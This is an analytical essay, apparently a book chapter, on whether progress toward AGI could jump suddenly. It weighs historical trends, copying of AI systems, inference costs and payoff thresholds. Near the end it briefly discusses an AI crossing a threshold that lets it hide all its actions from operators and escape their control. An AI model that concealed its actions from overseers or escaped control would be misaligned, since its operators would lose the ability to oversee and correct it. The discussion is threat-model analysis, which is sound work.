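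At first sight, the low base rate of jumps is no reason to doubt that the first human-level AI would start far above earlier systems, because AI Impacts left rises from zero out of its count. Every new kind of thing causes at least one such rise. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, and the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. Other inventions may have taken much more important measures from zero to a high level, but the count doesn't show how often this has happened.

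A rise from zero can't be measured in years of past progress, because there is no earlier progress to compare it with. AI Impacts instead counts a technology as starting high if its start has a large effect on society. It then asks how often new technologies start high on measures that people care about, and whether AGI is more likely to do so than other technologies.

Some technologies clearly start high on measures that don't matter. The first aeroplane did not go very far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody reached that width by gradually enlarging much smaller flying machines. If a technology can start high on width, perhaps it can also start high on something more important.

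### Why AGI might be especially likely to start high

One reason AI Impacts gives is that AGI would be the first member of an unusually new class, so it could begin progress on measures where nobody has made any. Novelty affects how many measures start from zero, but not how high they start.

Another reason is that AGI would eventually be very valuable. Fully developed AGI would far exceed present abilities in many areas, so even the most basic working version might have unusually large effects. AI Impacts knew of no general tendency for technologies that later become very important to begin with bigger jumps, though it had not searched for one. Among the jumps of more than ten years that it had verified by 2018, it thought only nuclear weapons were arguably very important.

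The remaining reason is that AGI may have no useful low-quality versions. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the case for this well enough to explain it. It guesses that people may have in mind a key algorithm that delivers nearly everything at once, or a product that is useless when half-finished, like a word processor. The whole argument depends heavily on this claim, because if AGI can exist in a poor but working form, somebody will probably build that form first, however new the technology is and however much it will eventually be worth.

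If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then humans are evidence that a general intelligence can exist well below the ideal. Humans also didn't quickly go far beyond their current level after reaching it. The usual explanation is that a brain can't easily get more hardware. An AI could, and Yudkowsky imagines one running some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The first AGI might therefore start at a low level but not stay there long.

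### Whether a broader measure would jump too

AI Impacts mainly replies that anything important would show up in some broader measure that people were already improving. It finds it hard to imagine AGI having a trait that revolutionizes the economy without a sudden rise in something older, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If no broader measure jumps, the new trait can't matter much. For example, when Apple releases an OS X update, the number of people using that version jumps from zero, but the number of people using operating systems does not jump.

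The reply shows that an important high start for AGI would also be an ordinary jump in a broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit. Important firsts would therefore appear in the count of jumps, and ordinary jumps are rare. This doesn't rule out a high start, because someone who already thinks AI is an exception to the base rate can accept the reply and expect the ability to make a profit to jump as well.

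The later count of 38 trends includes several cases like this. The first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile each began a new kind of technology. Each also caused a large jump in the top speed, by any method, at which people could send a message or a military payload across the Atlantic. These cases fit the inference that a technology that starts high will also cause a jump on a broader measure. They fit less well with AI Impacts' view in 2018 that no technology was likely to start high on any interesting measure, though the first cable was so slow that its record may not be very interesting.

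AI Impacts would reconsider if someone found a technology that started high on a measure that mattered while every broader measure continued as before. Penicillin may be the closest counterexample, since American deaths from syphilis did not drop suddenly when it arrived. But deaths depend on both how well a drug works and how many patients get it, and penicillin may not have started far above the older treatments.

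Penicillin does illustrate a practical difficulty. The broad measures with good records, such as deaths, output and profits, depend on how quickly people adopt a technology. The *ability* to turn resources into profit might jump long before anyone's profits did. Yudkowsky thinks the company that ends the world could use the same AI to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have taken a few more years to approve it. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at how unusual new technologies affect very broad measures.

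It would also reconsider if history showed that technologies that became very valuable tended to start high or cause jumps, or if someone produced a further argument about AGI in particular. The historical evidence is mixed, since nuclear weapons jumped but printing did not clearly do so. A comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggests other candidates, which it calls "cheap physics hacks", including the Bessemer process for steel and the Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes for aluminium. Any jumps these caused would be in the price of metals that people could already make, so they would be evidence that valuable technologies can jump but not a counterexample to the broader-measure reply.

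### The slightly worse version

Christiano's general argument for gradual progress is also an argument against starting high. It has three premises:

1. It is easier to figure out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself.
2. Many people are trying to make it.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as good.

Somebody will therefore make the slightly worse version first. An extremely powerful AI system will come after one that is a little less powerful and already speeds up the economy almost as much. The same is true of the system before that, so the effects build up over a series of systems.

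Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he doesn't treat it as a law. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

He expects exceptions mostly where the second premise fails. In a small field, one well-funded newcomer can leap ahead. He explains DeepMind's success at Go this way, since individual programmers had set the records for years before it. AI as a whole was already much bigger by 2021, when he estimated worldwide spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year.

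Yudkowsky mainly disputes the third premise. He argues that an earlier AI with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one need not have 95% of its intelligence, and that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal that hardly anyone outside the field notices. The same rate of progress later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, and it transforms society.

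A warning is also of little use if it comes just before the event. Astral Codex Ten offers a comparison that it admits is forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to AI's history since the mid-1950s, then the seven million years between the first human ancestors and modern humans correspond to about one year. Chimpanzee-level AI would arrive only about a year before human-level AI, and it probably couldn't double the size of the economy.

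### Aeroplanes, nuclear piles and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky supports his attack with inventions that had technical precursors but no useful ones. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but none of those prototypes made a powered flight, even a much slower one. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

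His clearest case is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. He says an almost critical pile existed one hour earlier. Below the critical threshold, neutrons multiply by the same formula as the learners in Ngo's chain, so physicists who measure them can tell that the threshold is approaching, but the reaction can't sustain itself until the pile reaches it.

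These examples show that a technology can begin abruptly, but they are weaker evidence that it can start at a high level, because most of these inventions had little practical effect at first. The Flyer's longest flight on its first day lasted 59 seconds, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came 16 years later. Christiano replies that people had to make the plane much better before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an industry as they did so. The Chicago pile produced about half a watt on its first run. Bitcoin had no close precursor by Yudkowsky's standard, but it was worth almost nothing in its first year. In each case, the first working version was the weak version that Christiano's argument predicts.

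The comparison with Amazon has a different problem: market share can't measure how useful a slightly worse version is before the better one exists, which is what Christiano's premise is about. Customers can leave a slightly worse shop for a better one, so a rival with most of Amazon's ideas might end up with only a small fraction of Amazon's sales.

The atomic bomb is a much better example for Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten explains his view that there was no "slightly worse nuke" to give warning. Splitting uranium releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so even a very inefficient atomic bomb was far more powerful than any conventional one. The Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium and still released as much energy as thousands of times its own weight in TNT. A new kind of technology starts far above earlier ones when even its worst working version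 performs much better than the best of the old kind.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the first AGI could start far above earlier systems. He imagines that in 1800 an alien tells people that new physics will one day let them destroy a city with a bomb. He thinks they should guess the first such bomb's power from the physics and almost entirely ignore how weak the first steam engine was. For AGI, he would reason from what general intelligence has already let humans do.

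Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to depart from the historical pattern, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He had no reason to think that a human brain is a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. He would therefore start from a low probability, 5% in his illustration, and raise it if he learned something specific about AI that justified it.

Much of the disagreement is thus about whether AGI will be a scaled-up version of existing AI. Yudkowsky thinks it could instead resemble a program that doesn't work at all until its developer learns one particular technique for training neural networks. Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doesn't expect it at the leading ones, because their developers have already found the easy improvements.

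Yudkowsky also doubts that leading projects will have close rivals, because outstanding people often don't. He says Steve Jobs searched for a successor 90% as good as himself and couldn't find one, even with Apple's money to offer. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling what somebody had told him. Ngo also noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Christiano's more important objection is that he predicts technologies from the record of earlier technologies, and that method makes no prediction about how much people differ.

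### New systems on steeper curves

Soares says that people who describe his view as a belief in "discontinuity" have usually misunderstood it. He expects an AI that rewrites itself to gain intelligence in leaps, but his main point is about new designs. He expects people to build AI in different ways, each with its own curve of improvement. Some of these curves will be very steep just after the system starts to work, just as the quality of Google's search engine rose steeply when it went from not working to working at least a little. He thinks a new system might sometimes overtake all of human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its developers get it running.

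Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean a large gap between one system and the next, and replied that a leap during training matters only if it produces such a gap.

Soares's and Grace's descriptions can fit the same events. Suppose the best existing AI doubles its score every year and has reached 100. A rival design improves tenfold every two months and has also just reached 100, after earlier prototypes that scored 1 and 10 and attracted no interest. Two months later, its next prototype scores 1,000, which is about three years and two months ahead of the earlier trend. Soares would emphasize the rival's steep curve, and Grace would emphasize the gap between 100 and 1,000.

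The size of the first jump depends on when people start to use the new design. If they adopt it when it reaches 100, the existing trend continues at first and then bends sharply upwards. If nobody outside the project hears of it until it reaches 10,000, it starts very high. Christiano accepts that a competitor improving at a faster rate can win by a large margin, but he is betting that people will start using the new design while it is still slightly worse than the old one.

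That is reasonable to expect if many people are looking for a better approach and can recognize one. It is less likely if the curve is as steep as Soares suggests. In the example, the rival goes from a tenth of the best existing score to matching it in two months, which leaves little time for anyone to notice the rival and use a weak version of it.

### Language models as a test

Language models are the best test so far, because they were the first AI systems that could attempt almost any intellectual task a person can put into words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks but did most of them far worse than competent people. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" and thought it less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Later models improved over several years while the public used them.

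He also thought GPT-3 had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete, like a self-driving car that does very well in 99% of situations and is almost worthless as a result. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still very stupid. Later models succeeded despite making plenty of mistakes, which supports Christiano. A writer can throw away a bad draft much more easily than a passenger can take over from a car that has made a mistake. The success of these models is also evidence against the claim that general AI can't exist in useful low-quality versions.

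The two also disagreed about Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021 that writes computer code. Yudkowsky said it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best coding assistant was not useful. Christiano replied that Codex was a radically better demonstration but was not useful yet either. He argued that whether a technology jumps depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after the point when it would have a very large impact. He thought Codex had been built somewhat before that point, and he expected it to become more useful in fairly smooth steps.

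Coding models have developed much as Christiano expected. Programmers first used them to complete lines and short functions, then to write longer pieces of code, and later to carry out whole jobs. But Yudkowsky had not predicted otherwise, since he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

Language models also support part of Yudkowsky's argument. GPT-2 used many of the main ideas behind GPT-4, including the Transformer and training on next-token prediction, but it was nowhere near 10% as useful. So sharing most of a later system's technology doesn't guarantee a tenth of its effect. However, this is a poor test of Christiano's third premise, which is about slightly worse systems, because GPT-2 was vastly worse than GPT-4 and developers built many systems in between.

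They could do this because developers can build AI models of almost any size. A developer can train a smaller model, or stop training early, and get one that works somewhat less well. Using a little less uranium doesn't produce a slightly worse atomic bomb, because below a certain amount there is no explosion. As long as developers keep improving language models by adding computing power, data and a steady supply of small innovations, there should be a useful system not far below each new one.

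Public attention can still jump when ability doesn't. The number of people using chatbots rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, although the model behind it was only a modest improvement on models OpenAI already sold.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, much more advanced than anything on sale. Christiano thinks that, if so, there should be some precedent for prototypes that go straight from having no effect to having a large one. If the world could end that way, he argues, products worth $100 billion a year should be able to appear just as suddenly. Yudkowsky expects regulation to hold most such products back, so their absence wouldn't change his mind. That makes his view harder to test, though he would expect big jumps in income to be more likely in lightly regulated businesses such as coding assistants.

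The record of language models is much weaker evidence about a different kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects. Yudkowsky never thought that GPT-3 was on a smooth path to AGI, and a new design might have no useful weak versions even though language models had many. But any new design would have to compete with existing language models. In 2018, a system with the abilities of an average office worker would have been far ahead of all other AI. The same system would now be worse than existing models at many tasks, so a new design has to start much higher than before to cause a jump. The hardware overhang makes a jump more likely, since companies could quickly switch the huge data centres they have built for language models to a promising new design.

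## Running many copies at once

Those data centres could also run a huge number of copies of a new system as soon as it existed. AI Impacts lists two arguments that this could make AI progress jump, one of which it calls "deployment scaling". Developing the first human-level AI takes an enormous research effort, but making another copy takes almost none, so one system could soon become a great many. The world's total intelligence would then leap, and the part outside human brains would leap even more.

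The "train vs. test" argument is based on three uses of computing power: searching for a good design, training a system with that design and running the finished system. Searching seems to take much more than training, and training much more than running. Anyone with enough computing power to find and train a human-level AI would therefore already have enough to run vast numbers of copies.

### How many copies

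As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company trains a system with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its machines therefore perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same machines can run about 580,000 copies as soon as training ends.

In general, the number of copies is

N = C / (T × r)

where C is the computing power used in training, T is the length of training in seconds and r is what one copy needs per second. A company that trains for twice as long needs half as many machines, so it can run only half as many copies afterwards. If its earlier experiments took ten times as many machines as the final training run, those could run another 5.8 million. Actual numbers may be lower, because chips often work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one.

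Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the number of copies of a leading model in the "millions", according to Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Amodei also thinks current systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Other assumptions give far more copies. A comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* discusses a forecasting model in which, by default, training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much compute as running it for one human working year. In the example above, the ratio is only about 700,000.

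### The slightly worse audio player

AI Impacts replies that almost every product takes a lot of effort to develop and much less to reproduce, especially software, which doesn't need a factory. If easy copying caused jumps, they would be common. AI Impacts thinks they are rare because a new product usually replaces something slightly worse that was already widespread. A better audio player can spread to a huge number of computers, but each of them already has a player that is nearly as good. People also adopt the new one gradually, since the old one still works.

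The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a company runs 580,000 copies of an old model that each do 100 units of work a day, and a new model does 110 for the same running cost. If the company replaces every copy overnight, total work rises from 58 million units to 63.8 million. That is a 10% gain, and it would be 10% with any number of copies. If nothing useful was running before, the total jumps from zero, but only because the new system was already far ahead of everything else.

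AI Impacts therefore concludes that the deployment scaling argument rests on a confusion, unless some other large jump has already happened. It grants that human-level AI developed in 2018 might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, because it would have been much better than whatever those computers were running. But that system would have been a jump before anyone copied it, so AI Impacts thinks copying can hardly cause a jump, though it may amplify one. It considers the train vs. test argument similarly weak, but thinks it is more likely to have missed a stronger form of that one.

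Today the slightly worse software is language models. Companies already run them on enormous numbers of chips, so a new system would mostly replace older ones.

The number of copies can still rise suddenly when a company switches machines from training a new model to running it. A company that used half its machines for training could double the number of copies this way. This would be a one-time gain, and it wouldn't last long if the company soon started training the next model. It would equal two years of progress on a measure that doubles every two years.

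Copying also removes a delay that limited earlier jumps. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, but the United States exploded only three in 1945, including one in a test, because the material for each took so long to produce. A company with a far superior AI could run it on all of its machines within days. This is a good reason to expect a jump in AI to take effect faster than earlier jumps did, but it doesn't make a jump more likely.

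### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano has another reply to the train vs. test argument. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. An earlier, cheaper system could also have given somebody a large military advantage to use against the project. By the time the project finishes training, slightly weaker systems should already be at work on a similar scale.

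Scaling laws give this some support. With an exponent of 0.05, typical of language models, halving the computing power used in training raises prediction error by only about 3.5%. The resulting system should be only a little worse on most tasks.

Yudkowsky agrees that a more primitive system would make money if progress were smooth in the technology, in the thinking it produces and in what that thinking can achieve, but he disputes that it is. Evolution could produce *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human, before us, but *Homo erectus* did not build a slightly worse version of our civilization. He expects a world-conquering AI to gain its power by improving itself or crossing some threshold, and half the money might not buy half that power. A company might make a fortune selling superb translation software for six months without affecting what happened next.

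He also thinks Christiano assumes that everyone can control the most powerful AI they can build. If they can't control it, sensible developers would hold back an AI that could transform the world, and nobody would earn the six months of profits.

Christiano's reply is therefore only as strong as his arguments against thresholds and rapid self-improvement. The train vs. test argument, in turn, needs separate support for the existence of a threshold, because a huge stock of hardware makes a threshold more dangerous but is not evidence that one exists.

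### When each answer costs more

Both arguments assume that running a copy takes little computing power. This has become less certain since developers introduced reasoning models, which need much more inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. Ord points out that if a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the same machines can run only 1% as many copies. In the example above, the number of copies would fall from 580,000 to 5,800. The company could instead run all 580,000 at a hundredth of the speed, but they would do no more work in a day than the 5,800.

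Each copy's work also becomes more expensive. Suppose a professional charges $50 for an hour's work, and an AI that needed no extra thinking could do it for $1. An AI that needs 100 times as much computing power would cost $100, twice as much as the professional. Ord thinks there may be a period when human-level AI exists but costs more than human labour. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of it, and safety researchers could study it, before it transformed society. The owner of a cheap system, by contrast, could immediately earn large profits and spend them on more chips and more copies.

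Ord cites an estimate that giving a system ten times as much computing power to think about each task improves results about as much as three to ten times as much initial training, and that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Extra thinking helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as some mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. Users can also limit the extra cost to hard problems. For example, they might spend 1,000 times as much on a difficult piece of mathematics as on a simpler question.

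AI's best results at any price can therefore improve well before AI can do much work at an ordinary price. A rich developer can quickly improve the best results by spending heavily on a few problems, while the amount of affordable work grows as running costs fall. A jump is more likely in the best results than in the amount of affordable work, and it would give some warning of what AI could later do cheaply.

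That warning may not reach the public. Developers can have an expensive system solve many problems and then train a new model on its solutions, so that the new model needs less thinking to do equally well. Ord considers the effects of this much harder to predict, but it could shorten the time to AGI and leave outsiders knowing less about the best systems. If a developer did it in secret, only the developer would see the expensive version, and the first system the public saw would be both very capable and cheap to copy.

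### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI gave an example of what many copies can achieve together. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), nobody knew for roughly 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model that OpenAI had not released, found a case in which it does. A computer then checked the proof in the programming language Lean.

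The agents needed about 88 hours. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, each produced about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second. One agent writing at that speed would have needed about a hundred years to produce the same output.

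The agents also used a great deal of computing power. OpenAI had set them to work on several famous problems at once, and they produced about 300 billion tokens in total. Willison calculates that this much output would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes. The unreleased model's real running cost may be quite different, but this very good result was clearly very expensive.

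The 10,000 agents worked in groups that pursued different lines of reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas from one group to another, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Treating the attempts as separate is still a useful simplification for seeing what copying can do. If n agents work separately and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

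| Chance that one agent succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

In all three rows, a single agent would fail almost every time, but a group of 10,000 would go from usually failing to almost always succeeding within two tenfold improvements. This may be the best candidate for the stronger argument that AI Impacts suspected it had missed, because the group's success can surprise even people who test the model carefully. But the model improves by the same amount whether one copy is running or 10,000, and a developer could also have got from 10% to 63% by running ten times as many copies of the weaker model.

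The Navier–Stokes proof looks much more like amplification than a jump caused by copying. OpenAI says it began the project partly because of a "step change" in the performance of its internal model. If running more copies had been enough, it could have run thousands of copies of an older model. It also began the project after hearing rumours that somebody had already solved two Millennium Prize problems.

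Those rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI launched its agents. Expert mathematicians with weaker AI were already close, so OpenAI's agents probably brought the proof forward by weeks or months rather than decades. The two efforts may not have been entirely independent. OpenAI says its agents never saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

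The internal model itself may still have been a jump. A proof can't settle this, because even a small improvement can be enough to turn an unsolved problem into a solved one. A better test would be to give the same problem to 10,000 copies of the previous model, with the same help from researchers. OpenAI's published figures cover only the new model.

Copying had a clearer effect on the competition between the two teams. Buckmaster and Alpöge had built a lead over almost a year, but OpenAI had its own proof four days after hearing the rumour. A rival with enough machines can use copies to catch up, although people who worry about a decisive lead usually imagine the leader running huge numbers of them.

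## Payoff thresholds: smooth technical progress and sudden gains in value

For many goals, such as solving an open mathematical problem, a small technical improvement can make the difference between failure and success. AI Impacts calls this the "payoff thresholds" argument and illustrates it with boats, which may improve gradually for centuries until one can reach the next island. If the island is 50 kilometres away, increasing a boat's range from 10 to 49 kilometres doesn't help with trading there, but increasing it from 49 to 51 makes that trade possible. Similarly, AI's technical performance might improve smoothly while its economic value, or its ability to take over the world, jumps.

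### Paying to cross the line early

AI Impacts replies that value should be smoother than technical performance. If crossing a threshold would bring an outsized gain, people will spend more and more on crossing it, until the cost offsets much of the gain. In its example, a gun is 100 times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second than at just under, and existing guns fire at 100 metres a second. Manufacturers will work on a 500 m/s gun even if it ends up costing nearly 100 times as much as an ordinary one.

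Suppose an ordinary gun costs $80, so 100 of them cost $8,000. A 500 m/s gun, which is as useful as all 100, would cost $12,000 this year, and better tools and materials reduce that by 10% a year. For four years nobody wants one. In the fifth year the cost falls to $7,873, and manufacturers switch. The best gun on the market is suddenly five times as fast, but buyers save less than 2% for the same usefulness. From then on, a dollar buys about 11% more usefulness each year. If ordinary guns had been improving more slowly than that, value per dollar starts to grow faster but doesn't jump.

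The same could happen with the island. Somebody would probably get there early in an oversized boat with hardly any room for cargo, and trade would grow from there.

This works only if people know about the threshold in advance. Suppose nobody realizes that 500 m/s matters until the cost of such a gun has fallen to $800. The first army to try one gets the usefulness of 100 guns for the price of ten, so value for money jumps tenfold. It must also be possible to reach the threshold sooner by spending more. If a fast gun needs an alloy that nobody has discovered, manufacturers can't build an early, expensive version, and the gun may be cheap as soon as somebody finds the alloy.

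Manufacturers must also be free to compete. A manufacturer with no rivals could wait until the fast gun was cheap to develop and keep the difference as profit. A government ban would also hold back the gains, which would then arrive all at once when the ban ended.

### What the atomic bomb cost

AI Impacts admits that its reply is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well supported the reply is, but it offers nuclear weapons as one supporting case. According to Grace, the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

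| Explosive | Year | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, cost of making one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, average including development | 1946 | $111,000 |

The evidence is weak, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The figure for the cost of making one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot Charles Sweeney, just before take-off, what his bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, so finished conventional bombs cost more. The cost of delivery also matters. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace 2015) notes that one plane could carry an atomic bomb, while an equivalent load of small bombs needed many planes, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs.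 The cost of destroying a city may therefore have jumped even if the cost of the explosive did not.

The history also doesn't fit the gun example very well. As Grace points out, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible until a few years before the first one was built. Nobody was putting off building them until they got cheaper.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests another way that spending could have offset the gain. The United States was at war and may have kept paying to get the bomb sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. Enriching uranium by several methods in parallel accounted for around half of the project's cost, and other countries later built their first bombs for much less. She calls these guesses speculative. If they are right, an unforeseen technology can arrive without a jump in value for money, provided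 people learn of it a few years ahead and are in enough of a hurry.

Yudkowsky is unimpressed by this kind of accounting. He told Christiano that somebody could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano treats the bomb as the biggest exception to gradual progress. Even so, he thought it took a few more years and tens of billions of dollars more before it significantly improved destruction or deterrence per dollar, and that the improvement was not enormous even then. For comparison, AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons in a 2013 American plan would cost about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, 26 times less than TNT in 1920.

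Nuclear weapons are the reverse of the boat example, because the technical measure itself jumped. People often attribute the jump to critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that critical mass explains very little of it. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress every year. She attributes the jump to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI.

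### Planes and missiles across the Atlantic

Crossing the Atlantic is much more like reaching an island. Passenger steamships took more than ten days to cross in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Liners gradually got faster and still held the record for the fastest crossing when the First World War ended.

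The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But a non-stop crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first planes flew a few hundred feet. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, planes averaged about four times the liners' record speed, which accounts for the 351-year jump.

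Planes could have produced this jump even if their speed and range had both improved steadily. Their speed was rising much more quickly than that of ships, but their short range kept them from competing for the record until they were already much faster. If range had not mattered, planes would have taken the record when they were about as fast as ships, and the record would have started to rise faster without jumping. The longer a second requirement holds back a fast-improving technology, the bigger the jump when the technology meets it.

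For ballistic missiles, speed and range are linked. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to be fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its maximum range is

R = v²/g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first intercontinental missile would have caused a jump of less than 100 years only if its speed over the ground had been below 2,314 knots. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, that means a launch speed of about 1,680 metres a second and a range of only about 290 kilometres. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in the 1950s therefore had to beat the planes by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7 reached about 10,000 knots in 1957, a jump of roughly 500 years. It cut the shortest time for sending a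 weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Grace thinks someone who watched both trends could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and physics gave the speed a rocket needed to cross an ocean. The record for Atlantic crossings gave no warning, because rockets didn't affect it until they could make the trip. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how much systems are improving at work that something else, such as unreliability or a legal ban, still prevents them from doing.

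Such measurements may be hard to get. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that governments are unlikely to recognize a critical threshold in a rival's AI before the rival reaches it. It cites Americans' shock at Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the more recent surprise at how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek built its models.

Neither crossing brought an equally large jump in value. Alcock and Brown were competing for a newspaper's cash prize, but Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the ocean to 1945, when one of the new airliners carried 12 passengers. In 1950, 312,000 people flew across. The R-7 was a poor weapon. New Space Economy says it was slow to launch, needed sites too big to hide, and was soon replaced by better missiles. Its political effect was much more abrupt.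 A modified R-7 launched Sputnik, which pushed ballistic missiles to the top of the American government's agenda, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (2009).

The 1919 jump also shows that competition smooths progress only on the measure people are competing on. Liner companies competed to make the fastest Atlantic crossing, and AI Impacts found that progress in crossing speed was much more gradual in the liner era than in the age of flight, when record times seem to have been less of a goal. In 1919 several teams were racing to make the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, so their speed was a by-product.

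This fits AI Impacts' broader collection of trends, in which product features jumped far more often than measures of how well a product did its main job. Smooth progress can therefore cross a threshold and make a narrow measure jump, but these cases give little support to the claim that value usually jumps too.

### Thresholds that nobody pays to cross

Yudkowsky thinks some thresholds come from the situation in which people use a technology, and that investment won't smooth them away. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would still get caught, so it would have good reason to behave. A small gain in ability that let it hide everything would remove that reason, and could completely change what the AI does.

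Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without provoking devastating retaliation, which none has been able to do since the late 1950s. The threshold for this could be sharp. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and its rival has an independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 90%, the rival has about a 0.003% chance of destroying them all. At 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

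Spending can soften this threshold somewhat, because both countries know about it and the threatened one can pay to hide more weapons. But the gun example doesn't apply to an AI that escapes its operators' control. No customer wants that, so nobody will pay extra to make it happen early.

Christiano's answer is a form of his argument about slightly worse versions, and it doesn't depend on customers. He argues that if one system can do something in a day, another could have done it in a month several years before. This is persuasive when a slow success still counts, but less so when a partial success is a failure. For example, if the goal is to destroy 100 weapons, an earlier system that can destroy only 90 has failed rather than succeeded slowly.

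Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how thoroughly investors search for opportunities. Christiano is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in an example chosen because it succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, because important inventions often come from neglected parts of large fields. Spending on AI has grown enormously since this 2021 argument, so people are now less likely to overlook a threshold that would make them rich. That growth is much weaker evidence about thresholds that nobody wants AI to cross.

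### Why AI in particular?

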